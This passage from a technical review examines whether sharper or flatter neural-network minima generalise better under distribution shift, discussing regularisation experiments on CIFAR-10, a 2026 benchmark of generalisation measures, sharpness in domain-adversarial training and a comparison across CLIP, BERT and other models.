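Mason-Williams and colleagues controlled the training conditions more tightly. For each of ten random seeds, they trained several copies of a network with the same starting weights, data order and learning rate. The copies differed only in whether they used augmentation, SAM or a penalty on large weights. The table shows the averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Relative sharpness is the κ of Petzka and colleagues, and training accuracy is the published test accuracy plus the published generalisation gap.

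| Training | Relative sharpness | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 35 | 100 | 72.0 | 58.6 |
| Weight penalty | 60 | 100 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| SAM | 75 | 100 | 79.4 | 66.3 |
| Weight penalty and SAM | 89 | 100 | 80.2 | 67.1 |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 99.0 | 88.6 | 68.8 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 97.7 | 90.8 | 71.4 |

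The networks without regularisation were the flattest and among the least accurate, while the sharpest were the most accurate. But regularisation raised accuracy more on ordinary images (by up to 18.8 points) than on corrupted ones (by up to 12.8). The regularised networks were better overall, so the results aren't evidence that sharpness is a particular advantage under a shift.

The higher sharpness may partly reflect lower confidence. Walter and colleagues showed that κ at the final layer contains a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Networks trained without regularisation had an average training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a 99.99% probability for the correct class. Augmentation raised κ 84-fold, and a drop in that probability to 99% would raise it a hundredfold if nothing else changed. Mason-Williams and colleagues used measures that account for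 rescaling between layers, but not for the scale of the output scores.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and it reached almost the same low training loss, so it must have been about as confident as the network trained on correct labels. Although it had memorised random labels, its relative sharpness was only 47, compared with 34 for the correct labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer another explanation, that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network learned. The two explanations are compatible, but comparing networks at equal confidence would show how much of the difference in sharpness remains.

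A test of different SAM radii makes it doubtful that sharpness caused the gains in robustness.

| SAM radius | Relative sharpness | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 35 | 100 | 58.6 |
| 0.0025 | 22 | 100 | 60.1 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 100 | 66.3 |
| 0.25 | 4,876 | 93.3 | 68.5 |
| 0.5 | 4,156 | 64.5 | 52.8 |

Radii of 0.05 and 0.25 made the network sharper than ordinary training did, and also more accurate on corrupted images. A radius of 0.0025 improved accuracy on corrupted images too, but made the network flatter. At a radius of 0.5, the network was sharper than with ordinary training but less accurate on corrupted images. It also failed to fit a third of the training data, so its final weights can hardly be called a minimum.

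Sharpness could also rise without any benefit. On CIFAR-100, a weight penalty alone raised relative sharpness from 32 to 137, while accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.9%. Mason-Williams and colleagues leave open whether sharpness itself improves robustness, but their results show that a regulariser can make a network more robust without making it flatter.

### Choosing a network by its flatness

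Flatness did better in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026). Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues asked whether any measure computed from the training data can identify the network that will lose the least accuracy on altered images. They trained many versions of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly altered images.

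They compared 40 measures on 26 sets of similar networks. For each measure and set, they chose the network with the best value of that measure and scored the choice's regret from 0 for the best network in the set to 1 for the worst.

| How to choose the network | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, scaled by distance from the starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Lowest sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
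| Lowest sharpness after one SAM step | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Highest accuracy on ordinary validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

Choosing a flat network was much better than choosing at random. It also had a lower average regret than choosing by validation accuracy, but the intervals overlap widely. The intervals may also be too narrow, because some of the 26 sets share the same networks.

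The score is based on the gap between a network's training accuracy and its accuracy on altered images, so it can favor a network that does worse on those images. For example, a network with 99% training accuracy and 70% accuracy on altered images has a gap of 29 points. A network with 80% and 60% has a gap of only 20 points, so it gets the better score.

This problem is probably small in the main comparison, because Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so these networks can be wrong on at most 1.4% of the training examples. If the training accuracy used to calculate the gap was measured under the same conditions as the loss, a smaller gap nearly always means higher accuracy on altered images. But Nakai and colleagues didn't set this threshold in advance, and some of their comparisons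 changed when they removed it.

They also looked at the drop in accuracy from ordinary test images to altered ones, which doesn't involve training accuracy. The measures were generally less informative about this drop, so part of what they predict is how well a network does on ordinary test images rather than how well it copes with the alteration.

The learning rate was a problem here too. For one architecture, Nakai and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one training setting. Many measures ranked the networks no better than chance when that setting was the learning rate. More of the measures, including several based on sharpness, were reliable when it was the weight penalty.

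The benchmark compares different groups of networks from those that produced the negative correlations in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Each set in the benchmark contains networks with the same architecture from the same series of training runs, and Nakai and colleagues don't list augmentation among the settings that varied. Their sets therefore resemble the groups of ResNets trained alike, in which flatter networks also did better.

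### One method, two losses

Domain-adversarial training is a method for cases in which unlabelled examples from the target are available during training. A feature extractor φ feeds both a classifier c, which predicts the label, and a discriminator D, which guesses whether an example comes from the source or the target. The usual objective is

$$\min_{\varphi,\,c}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\varphi, c) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}(\varphi, D),$$

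where L_task is the classification loss on labelled source examples, L_dom is the discriminator's loss and λ sets the balance between them. The discriminator tries to tell the domains apart, while the extractor tries to compute features that make this impossible.

Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, found that a smoother (flatter) minimum of the task loss made training more stable and improved accuracy on the target domain, but smoothness in the adversarial loss reduced that accuracy. They therefore recommend smoothing only the task loss.

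A likely reason is that the extractor depends on the discriminator to detect differences between the domains. A discriminator trained to perform well under weight perturbations may miss small differences, and the extractor then isn't trained to remove them. This result doesn't favour a sharper classifier, because the discriminator and its adversarial loss are used only during training.

### Comparing the cases

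The table leaves out domain-adversarial training, which compares two losses and not sharper and flatter networks.

| Networks | Starting point | Shift | Sharpness measure | Better on shifted data | Same on ordinary data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformers | Random weights | New styles and settings | Adaptive | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| CLIP models | Broad pretraining | New styles and settings | Adaptive, most versions | Sharper | No |
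| BERT models | Broad pretraining | Shortcuts fail | Average-case adaptive | Sharper on two of three parts | Partly |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets, pooled | Random weights | Image damage | Adaptive | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | Random weights | Image damage | Nearly all versions | Sharper | Yes |
| ResNet-18 with regularisation | Random weights | Image damage | Relative sharpness | Usually sharper | Yes |
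| Convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark | Random weights | Image damage and small alterations | Plain or scaled | Flatter | Not directly compared |

Damage such as noise and blur rarely changed whether sharper or flatter networks did better. When sharper networks did better on damaged images, they usually did better on undamaged ones too. The pattern changed most clearly for CLIP, when the shifted pictures differed in style, setting or difficulty. It changed in a similar but less consistent way for BERT, when shortcuts stopped working on the shifted data.

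The weights a model starts from may matter more than the kind of shift. The ImageNet transformers and the CLIP models were tested on the same shifted images, but only the CLIP models showed a clear change. Fine-tuning could preserve or damage the features CLIP already had, and the fine-tuning settings varied enough to do both. Networks that start from random weights have no comparable features to preserve.

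The sign of the correlation can depend on how sharpness is measured. Normalising the output scores turned a negative correlation into a positive one for the ImageNet transformers under average-case sharpness, and for the CIFAR-10 ResNets under worst-case sharpness. For CLIP, the correlation on shifted data stayed negative under most measures, so it's unlikely to be an artefact of how Andriushchenko and colleagues defined sharpness. The learning rate is a more serious objection to treating the correlation as causal, and a better measure of sharpness wouldn't remove it.
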